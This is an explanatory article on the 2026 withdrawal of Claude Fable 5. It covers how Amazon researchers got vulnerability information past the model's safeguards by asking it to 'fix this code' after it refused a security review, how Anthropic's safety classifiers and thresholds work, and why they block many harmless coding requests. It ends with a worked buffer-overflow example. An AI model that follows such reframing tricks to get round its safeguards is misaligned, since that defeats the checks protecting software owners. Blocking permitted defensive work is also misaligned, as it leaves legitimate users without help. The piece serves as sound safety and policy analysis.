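# Code-editing requests and AI safety filters: the case of Claude Fable 5

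## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the coding request behind it

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon gave Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's AI model, code that contained security flaws. The model refused to "review the code for security issues", but when they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote repairs, and a correct repair shows where the flaw was. The finding reached the White House within days of the model's launch. The US Commerce Department responded with export controls, and on 12 June Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for every customer. The controls lasted until 30 June, and the model became available again on 1 July.

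Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 to comply with a government order, after researchers at Amazon, a partner and investor of Anthropic's, reported one technique for getting past the model's safeguards. Short retellings can wrongly suggest that Anthropic had to recall the model because so many users had broken its defences. Some users did claim publicly to have defeated the safeguards at launch, but VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic disputed those claims, and press accounts of the order point to Amazon's finding instead.

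### The model and its safeguards

Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to answer written requests in words or computer code. The newer models can also open a software project's files, change them, run the result and keep working for long stretches without help. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic said the payments company Stripe had reported that the model took one day to make a change in a 50-million-line codebase that would have taken a whole team over two months by hand. Programmers routinely give such models code to edit, and "fix this" is about the most ordinary request they can make.

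The same skill is useful to attackers. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, such as a login check that specially worded input can bypass. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic finished in the spring of 2026, could find vulnerabilities that human experts had missed for decades and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for the public, so in April the company gave it to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let them find and patch vulnerabilities in their own software before criminals found them. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the programme had 12 launch partners, including Amazon, and later added about 40 more companies.

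On 9 June Anthropic released two products that share one newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for everybody, and Claude Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, was for the Glasswing partners. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, which sold Fable 5 from the start, described the pair in much the same way in its announcement. This arrangement explains much of the later alarm. Fable 5 has the same dangerous skills as Mythos 5, and only the safeguards keep ordinary users from using them, so officials who heard of a gap in the safeguards had reason to ask whether it gave users access to everything Mythos 5 can do.

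The most important of these safeguards is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it flags as potentially harmful. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and also "distillation", which means collecting a model's answers to train a competitor. The system normally passes a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model, and tells the user so. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and said at launch that under 5% of sessions involved one. The company also trains Fable 5 itself to decline dangerous requests, and reviews past traffic for patterns of misuse.

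A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Much of the press called the request "fix this code" a jailbreak, though whether it was one is disputed.

### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon's paper on the test is not public. Outsiders know of it only through two parties who read it, Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, both of whom opposed the order that followed. Moussouris founded Luta Security, which advises organisations on handling reports of software flaws, and Anthropic sent her the paper privately to ask for her opinion. Her account, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, describes how the test ran in more detail than Anthropic's does.

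The researchers used open-source software with known vulnerabilities listed in the public CVE catalogue, and new code with deliberately planted flaws. The mixture makes sense as a test because a model may have seen a catalogued flaw in its training data, but can hardly have seen one in code written for the experiment. In both cases, the researchers had known flaws to check the results against. The test did not measure the ability to find undiscovered vulnerabilities in mature software, which was the skill that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

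They gave the code to three models, Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, and asked them to review it for security issues. Moussouris reports that only Fable 5 refused, as one would expect of the model with the strictest safeguards. She does not say whether a classifier stopped the request or the model itself declined it.

When asked instead to "fix this code", Fable 5 complied and produced patches, which are changes to the code that remove a flaw. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, a report for the magazine Fortune, explains that the model had to find the vulnerabilities to write the fixes, so an attacker could use the same procedure to locate them. The second request therefore produced much of what Fable 5 had withheld when it refused the first.

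The researchers also turned the model's output into scripts that test whether the patches work, through what Moussouris calls a multistep and manual process. The three-word request alone therefore did not produce everything in the paper. Defenders routinely write such tests, since an untested patch may leave the vulnerability open.

Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that the technique led the model to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit the vulnerability. Moussouris's post mentions test scripts but no exploit. The two may well be describing the same thing, because a script that checks a patch often works by trying to exploit the flaw, but neither Anthropic nor Moussouris says so. Neither gives the number of programs in the test, the number of attempts, or how often the second request failed too.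 Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether "fix this code" worked nearly every time or on a handful of files.

Nearly all published accounts of the exact wording of the two requests rely on one reader of the paper, Moussouris. Kahn's report follows her post. The Atlantic interviewed her and reported the same contrast, in a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces along with her statement that Anthropic was not paying her. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. She is the only source for the refused request, but the accepted request has some separate support. On the evening of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

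Amazon has said little about the test. Its cloud security chief, Amy Herzog, did not mention it in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, an AWS post published on the eve of the model's return. She did write that Amazon's AI Red Team, which attacks systems with permission to find their weak points, had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections.

### How the finding reached the government

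The report that led to Fable 5's withdrawal came from a surprising source, Amazon. The company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan, and was selling Fable 5 to its cloud customers. Kahn could not establish exactly why Amazon decided to test the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic about them.

According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly notified Anthropic of the researchers' findings. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the findings to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged him to take them to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-driven attacks might threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed a wider concern about the hacking abilities of all the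 most advanced models, including those of other companies. This account relies largely on two unnamed people familiar with Amazon.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate effort, in which Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night to share a report on how it had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but does not name them or say what they had seen. The two accounts are compatible if Jassy's remark came before the written report, but they give rather different impressions of how hard Amazon pushed. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, adds that President Trump approved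 the decision.

Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. At a House hearing in July, he declined to confirm or deny Jassy's involvement. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked who had carried out that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the department. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said that it did not need their review.

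Jassy's call with Bessent could have started an evaluation without being the basis of it. But they spoke on a Thursday and the order went out on Friday afternoon, which left about a day for any study of Amazon's finding. The government may already have had doubts. The Washington Post reported, according to Herrera and Nolan, that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. However, a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the 9 June launch and had heard no objection.

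Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused a contract that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and the administration had told federal agencies to stop using them. More recently Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that officials had already approved, and officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, denied any connection between the order and the Pentagon dispute. A connection would be difficult to prove, but it is hard to believe that the same report would have led to the order if the company had been in good standing.

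Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or remove the models. Anthropic's side argued that the technique was simple and that other companies' models would do the same. The administration saw this as a brush-off. According to Sacks, in Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and the government then reluctantly issued the order. A source familiar with official thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened".

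### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that, until further notice, Anthropic must apply for a licence before sending the Mythos or Fable models to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", according to the Bloomberg text carried by NewsTimes (2026). Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

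The trade restriction led to a global shutdown because it applied to any "foreign person". Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, known as a "deemed export", even if that person is in California. The restriction therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. To keep serving Americans, the company would have had to start separating citizens from foreigners immediately among what it described as hundreds of millions of people, and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, but Anthropic cut off access for everyone because it could find no other way to comply at such short notice.

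Willison (2026) happened to record the withdrawal with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute through the evening. The model was still answering just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern Time, but a minute later the script received an error message that recommended Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an international law firm, identifies two legal grounds for the order in the letter. These are a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about goods that might end up with military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the department would be treating an AI model itself, rather than its underlying files, as controlled technology for the first time. In advisory opinions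 from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also held that using software remotely over the internet is not an export, and nearly everyone uses Fable 5 that way. The firm accepted that the concern about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but it called a licence requirement for every foreign person in every country unprecedented. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to have the directive struck down.

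According to Anthropic, the letter also gave no specifics about the security concern. Just Security, an online forum for national security law, noted that the government had published neither the order nor the reason for it. People with an interest or a strong opinion in the matter have argued publicly and in detail that "fix this code" was harmless, while the opposing case consists mostly of remarks by unnamed officials. The officials may be right, but outsiders cannot check what they believed the technique had unlocked.

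### The return

By Sunday 14 June, senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington. Two days later the talks were deadlocked and the controls were still in place. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, and Herrera and Nolan note that many specialists think no developer can currently achieve this. By 18 June, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a shared way of judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

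The government first eased restrictions on Mythos 5, the version without the cybersecurity safeguards. In a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations. For some days, selected American organisations could therefore use Mythos 5, while Fable 5, which had the safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone. This was presumably because the government knew who the Mythos users were and did not have to rely on a classifier to tell defenders from attackers.

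Four days later, on 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted by Cybersecurity News (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, starting with its own products, with the cloud platforms to follow. Bove (2026) reported the return the same day in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The model came back with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. Soon afterwards, Anthropic published a list of coding work that it does not intend its classifiers to block, including debugging and fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities.

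## How safety classifiers sort coding requests

Fable 5's refusal to review Amazon's test code could have come from the model's own training or from a classifier. The model's safeguards use different information, so one may still catch a request that another misses.

### From the request to the answer

The model can refuse a request in its own answer. It can draw on the whole conversation, including any files the user has opened and any reasons the user has given, but it can't check whether those reasons are true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the technical report released with the models, measures how well this training works by itself. Testers gave Mythos 5, with no classifiers running, 61 malicious coding requests, such as creating malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. They ran each request ten times. The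 model refused 90.25% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.64% of the permitted ones. Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% and helped with 94.84%, so the newer model was more useful to defenders but also let through about twice as many malicious requests. Because each set had only 61 prompts, a gap of five percentage points is equivalent to about three prompts.

The classifiers are meant to catch much of what this training lets through. They run separately from the model, so a user who talks the model out of a refusal does not turn them off. Anthropic made this point to SecurityWeek when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 at launch.

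Fable 5's cybersecurity filter has two stages. The first is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers the model produces internally as it reads and writes. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the second stage, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges. The system then combines the two results to decide whether to block.

Older designs used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. A request classifier can stop a dangerous task before the model writes anything, but it must predict what the answer will contain. An answer classifier checks the code itself, finished or partial, but may not have the user's request. Fable 5's second stage receives both the request and the answer. Even so, a repair can look much like any other edit, which partly explains why "fix this code" could succeed where a request for a review failed.

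In long coding tasks, the evidence builds up as the work goes on. Anthropic ran Fable 5's safeguards on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model received a vulnerable version of the software and the patch for it, and had up to 300 turns, or steps, to build an exploit. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. Anthropic said in its launch post that the classifiers had kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its cyber evaluations, so those early turns were presumably spent on groundwork. 10a Labs, a testing firm that spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past the safeguards, found a similar pattern. According to the system card, the firm concluded that the classifiers responded both to risky keywords and to the overall shape of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together.

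A security consultant under contract and a criminal with the same target may send identical requests, so no classifier can identify the sender from the text alone. Anthropic addresses this by controlling access. It gives Mythos 5 to selected organisations, and security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for looser safeguards on the Opus models.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the fallback model, Opus 4.8, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that the filter passes to it, but this is truer of some tasks than others. In a test of turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. In a test of reproducing a known vulnerability from a short description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. The fallback therefore removes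 most of the ability to write exploits but much less of the ability to reproduce vulnerabilities that have already been described.

Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards. Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists two kinds of work that they block, prohibited uses and high-risk uses. According to Anthropic, a user whose request fails twice can edit it and try again, and can also change the setting that switches models automatically.

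As a last layer, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including that of business customers, and analyses it for misuse. This can reveal attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests, as well as harmless requests that the system wrongly blocked. The analysis happens after the model responds, so it can't take back an answer. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining jailbreak slow and costly enough that the company can spot it before people use it at scale.

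Anthropic tested its safeguards together by having an automated attacker try to get several models to help with short offensive tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again whenever a safeguard stopped it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Many of the tasks were simple, so the 5% result may be a poor guide to serious attacks.

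### How Anthropic trains a classifier

Fable 5's filter descends from a system unrelated to code. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic built classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The team started with a plain-language list of the content to allow and the content to block, which it called a constitution. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry was allowed and purifying restricted chemicals was blocked. The team considered the list of permitted topics essential for limiting how many harmless requests the classifier blocks.

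An AI model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote requests covering every item on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team made more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also had a model invent new attacks, and added harmless requests collected from contractors. It then trained language models on the labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. To cover a new danger, the team can rewrite the lists and generate new examples, which is much faster than waiting for real attackers to supply them.

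Classifying answers is harder than classifying requests because the answer classifier must judge text that is still being written. After each token, a word or part of a word, it estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off. Ransomware and a backup program may both begin by listing the files in a folder, so the opening lines of an answer often don't show whether it will be harmful.

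Sharma and colleagues tested a first version by inviting 405 people to try to break it, of whom about 183 took an active part. They told participants how the system worked, gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody submitted a method that worked on all ten questions.

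This version may be very hard to break, but it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for practical use.

The team therefore built a second version, with a longer list of harmless topics and new limits to guard against chemical-weapons questions. On an automated set of jailbreak attempts that were not in the classifiers' training data, the guarded model blocked 95%, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased computation by 23.7%. These are good results, but participants in the paid contest spent their 3,000 hours attacking the earlier version, not this one.

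The scope of the rules also made a large difference. When the team applied the improved method to the wider set of weapons topics from the contest, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions that one universal jailbreak from a bounty programme eventually got past the first generation.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in using separate classifiers for requests and answers. If a user has the model answer in code words, the answer may look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the request. The team replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request while the model is writing. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious gaps, but used 50% more computing power than the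 earlier pair.

To save compute, the team put a lighter classifier in front of the original one. It screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to the original classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because the lighter classifier never refuses a request by itself.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe like Fable 5's. It multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm: p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the internal numbers, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. During training, the team averaged the totals over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not set off an alarm. They also made the points where the probe was most confident of harm count most, so the probe did not have to treat the harmless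 opening of a harmful answer as dangerous.

The model has already produced these internal numbers, so running the probe takes almost no extra compute. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe's compute at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. On real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second-stage classifier. The final score for those exchanges was a weighted average, with 55% from the probe and 45% from the second-stage classifier.

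| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious gaps per 1,000 test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the most solid result here. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model it guards. It measured the final system's refusal rate by running the classifiers in the background on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The rate was far below the 0.38% of 2025, though slightly above the rates of the previous two versions.

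The figures for serious gaps are less reliable, because they rest on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries respectively, and the team changed the questions and rewards along the way. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Nobody in the contest found one for the third system either, but expert testers outside the contest later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

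All of these numbers concern weapons. Programmers routinely deal with logins, crashes and memory errors, whereas few people have an innocent reason to ask about purifying a nerve agent. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues had already found that false positives were more noticeable among questions about chemistry. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic kept the two-stage design but trained the classifiers on harmful cyber exchanges, with extra weight on long tasks the model carries out on its own. The 0.05% refusal rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for coding requests.

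### Four categories of cybersecurity work

The list of permitted coding work that Anthropic published in July is part of a four-category scheme that its classifiers are meant to apply. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and tools for stealing data, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use covers work that security professionals do every day but that is also part of real attacks, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits. Low-risk dual use leans towards defence and includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Benign use includes debugging, installing patches and studying how a piece of malware works.

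For Fable 5, Anthropic intends to block all requests in the first two categories and none in the fourth. It expects to allow many requests in the third but still blocks "a large fraction" of them. Coding tasks appear in every category.

| Coding task | Category | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Writing secure code | Benign | Allow |
| Debugging ordinary software | Benign | Allow |
| Translating code into a more secure language | Benign | Allow |
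| Fixing a simple or already identified vulnerability | Benign | Allow |
| Finding a vulnerability that other models or tools can find | Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Finding a vulnerability that other widely available models cannot find | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Writing an exploit | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Writing, improving or debugging malware | Prohibited | Block |

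The verb in a request is therefore a poor guide to its risk. Debugging a shopping site is at the bottom of the risk scale, while debugging a computer worm is at the top. Fixing a flaw is benign if the flaw is simple or already identified, but the list does not cover fixing a subtle flaw that nobody has noticed, which involves finding it first.

The line between the two kinds of vulnerability finding is the hardest to apply. It depends on how well hidden the flaw is and on what other companies' models can do, which changes every few months. A classifier would have to infer both from a request that may contain only a file and one short sentence. Anthropic's reason for drawing the line there is still sensible enough, because if many available models can find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it mostly hurts the people who would repair it.

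Anthropic moved this line in September with the next model, Fable 5.1. According to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), every user may now ask it to find vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The classifiers still block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that customers receive, because attackers are more likely to have only those. The new rule separates dangerous requests from safe ones less precisely, since a subtle flaw in source code can be very valuable to an attacker, but it is much easier to apply because the classifier can usually tell source code from a binary.

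### The threshold and the safety margin

The classifier gives each exchange a score, and the system blocks exchanges that score at or above a decision threshold chosen by the developer. In practice, the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, so wherever the developer sets the threshold, the system will allow some harmful requests and block some harmless ones.

Sharma and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds by first deciding how many false positives they could accept. On one collection of real multi-turn conversations, for instance, they let the classifiers add at most half a percentage point to the false-positive rate. Among the thresholds that met this limit and two other limits, they chose the ones that stopped the most jailbreaks.

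Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block a band of requests that it considers probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic deliberately made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and said it knew that users would find the extra blocks frustrating.

The main reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which meant each missed request could do more harm. Anthropic also wanted to release the model's other abilities to everyone without waiting for a more accurate filter. The fallback made that choice easier, because a programmer whose request is wrongly blocked still gets an answer from a good model and loses less than they would from an outright refusal.

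A wide margin also gives some protection when the filter fails. A jailbreak may make a request look only slightly less dangerous, just enough to get it past the threshold. If the threshold is set well inside the range of harmless requests, that jailbreak probably gives access only to harmless work. A user who wants a working exploit has to make the request look much less dangerous. This protection depends on the requests in the margin being harmless, and in cybersecurity, people disagree about whether they are.

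The launch figure of under 5% of sessions is hard to interpret because it covers all of the classifiers, not only those for cybersecurity, and averages over all users, including people who never write code. Someone who works on login systems could run into the filter far more often. The figure also predates the July reopening, when Anthropic added a classifier that flags more ordinary coding.

A rate per session also isn't directly comparable to a rate per request. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one request in 1,000 and a coding session contains 50 requests. If the mistakes are random, nearly 5% of sessions will contain at least one. Long coding sessions can therefore make a fairly accurate filter seem error-prone. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic should reduce the trigger rate to 1% and then 0.1%, because the vast majority of requests are not malicious,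 while acknowledging that the problem is hard.

### Why most blocks fall on harmless requests

If harmful requests are rare enough, most of the requests a classifier blocks will be harmless, even if the classifier is very accurate. The following numbers are invented because Anthropic has not published how many of its coding requests are harmful.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 coding requests, 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1% of its blocks would be correct. Programmers could therefore find that the classifier is nearly always wrong when it blocks a request, even though it catches 99% of harmful requests.

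Moving the threshold changes both numbers at once. The other two settings in this table are invented as well.

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Looser | 90 | 10 | about 1,000 | about 8% |
| Original | 99 | 1 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Stricter | 100 | 0 | about 50,000 | about 0.2% |

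Moving from the looser setting to the original one stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each harmful request stopped. Moving from the original setting to the stricter one stops one more harmful request and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the last harmful request would have done. Blocking that many harmless requests may be justified if it prevents an attack on a hospital network, but it is unreasonable if the harmful request would only have found a bug that any other model could find. The choice of threshold therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's categories.

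The example overstates the filter's protection because it treats each harmful request as a single event. An attacker whose request is blocked can reword it and try again, so catching 99% of requests does not mean stopping 99% of attackers. However, repeated blocks leave a record, so the later monitoring can detect someone who sets off the filter 30 times in an afternoon, even if the thirty-first attempt works.

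Improving the classifier helps more than any change to its threshold. If the imaginary filter still caught 99 harmful requests but wrongly blocked only 0.05% of the harmless ones, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for real traffic, it would block about 500 harmless requests instead of 10,000, though five in six of its blocks would still be mistakes.

Developers can also change what their classifiers block. At launch, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on most biology and chemistry requests because Anthropic had made that filter broad to release the model sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. For coding, the change came in September with Fable 5.1, whose classifiers blocked significantly less defensive work than Fable 5's, but still more than those of Claude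 Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic said it had kept the filtering stricter than Opus 5's because of Fable 5.1's greater cyber capabilities, and that it was still working on the classifiers' accuracy.

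## Why asking for a repair can yield what asking for a review does not

A more accurate classifier helps only if the requests it should block differ from the ones it should allow. In Amazon's test, Fable 5 refused one request and accepted another, although a good answer to either would have revealed much the same information. The requests differed mainly in their instruction framing, meaning the stated task. The refused request asked for a security review, and the accepted one asked for a repair.

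### The argument and its premises

The argument that a repair reveals a flaw assumes that the model has to locate the flaw to repair it, and that anyone who compares the repaired code with the original can see where the flaw was. If both assumptions are true, a filter that allows repairs but forbids finding flaws has to distinguish between two tasks whose answers both reveal the most sensitive information, the flaw's location.

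Kahn used this reasoning to explain why an attacker might want the patches. Moussouris, in her post for Luta Security, drew the opposite conclusion from the same overlap. Defenders find, fix and test flaws in a continuous loop, so in her view the requests worked because they were defensive. Willison (2026) agreed, adding that security bugs are the most important kind for a coding model to fix.

Both premises hold often enough to matter, but each has exceptions. A programmer who replaces an old login routine with a well-tested library may remove a flaw that nobody had noticed. Translating a program into a language that manages memory automatically can remove many memory errors at once, without anyone locating them. On a smaller scale, a language model trained on thousands of correct versions of a common function may replace a flawed version with the usual one. It is hard to say whether the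 model then "found" the flaw, but an attacker would hardly care, as long as the changed code shows where the flaw was.

A patch shows where the flaw is most clearly when it is small and correct. If the model changes one line in a 500-line file, the reader knows where to look. If it also renames variables, tidies the loops and adds a dozen extra checks, the important change is much harder to pick out. But defenders also need the model to explain why a fix matters, as Moussouris points out, and a patch with an explanation is effectively a review.

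A patch can also be wrong, because the model may change a line that was fine or add a check that leaves the gap open. Amazon's researchers could tell good patches from bad ones because they had chosen code with known flaws. An attacker working on unfamiliar software would have only a list of possible flaws, and would need tests or expert judgement to tell which were real. Anthropic treats this as a limitation in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which gives a lower score for capability gain when only some of the outputs work and an expert has to choose between them.

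Even a correct patch doesn't give an attacker a working exploit. The flaw may be in a part of the program that no outsider can reach, or other protections may make it useless to an attacker. In the ExploitBench test, models that already had the patch still got up to 300 steps to build an exploit. But Anthropic acknowledges that people can sometimes build exploits from a public vulnerability report or a security patch, and gives this as its reason for blocking automatic exploit generation.

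So Anthropic tries to stop attackers after they have found an ordinary flaw, but tries to prevent very complex flaws from being found. The overlap between repair and review causes the most trouble with these complex flaws, because someone who asks Fable 5 to fix a file containing one is asking for what the policy forbids, perhaps without knowing it. If the file belongs to someone else's software, the requester also learns of the flaw before the software's maintainers do.

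### A worked example

This short C function copies text into a label. Elsewhere, the program has set aside room for 16 characters.

```c
#define LABEL_SIZE 16

void set_label(char *label, const char *text)
{
    size_t i = 0;
    while (text[i] != '\0') {
        label[i] = text[i];
        i++;
    }
    label[i] = '\0';
}
```

The loop copies one character at a time until it reaches `'\0'`, the marker that ends the text. It never checks whether the label is full. If the text has 40 characters, the function writes past the end of the label and overwrites whatever the program stores next to it. This is a buffer overflow, one of the first security mistakes that students of C learn about.

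Suppose a user asks a model to review the function. A good answer says that the loop doesn't check the length of the text and recommends a limit. If the user asks for a fix instead, the model can change a single line:

```c
    while (i < LABEL_SIZE - 1 && text[i] != '\0') {
```

The loop now stops after 15 characters, which leaves room for the end marker. The answer need not mention security, but the new condition is the only difference between the two versions, and a programmer who sees it knows that the old loop could run too far.

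The user might also ask for a test of the fix. The model would then write a few lines that give the function a 40-character text and check that the label holds the first 15 characters and that the neighbouring memory hasn't changed. The repaired function would pass this test, but the original would fail it or crash, confirming that the flaw was real.

| What the answer reveals | Review | Fix | Test for the fix |
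|---|---|---|---|
| Where the flaw is | Yes, in words | Yes, by comparison with the original | Only which function contains it |
| What kind of flaw it is | Yes, in words | Yes, from the added condition | Probably, from the overlong text |
| What input sets it off | In general terms | By inference: 16 characters or more | Yes, a working example |
| Whether the flaw is real | The model's opinion | The model's opinion | Yes, if someone runs the test on the original |
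| How to attack a computer with it | No | No | No |

The fix reveals nearly everything the review does. The test is less precise about the location, but it provides evidence the other two answers lack, even though asking for a test probably sounds the most innocent of the three requests. An attacker would still need to find a program in which text from outsiders reaches this function, and then a way to turn damaged memory into control of the computer.

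A filter that reads the whole exchange could detect the new condition in the loop. But programmers routinely add conditions like this, often just to prevent a crash or keep a long label from spoiling a screen, so a filter that blocked every such change would block a lot of ordinary programming. In this example it would also protect nobody, since any textbook describes the flaw.

A fix for a flaw that was hard to find can look almost identical to a fix for an obvious one. A model might add one short condition to a large, mature program and close a gap that experts had missed for 20 years. The patch itself would give the filter little evidence of how hard the flaw had been to find.

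### Three explanations of the refusal

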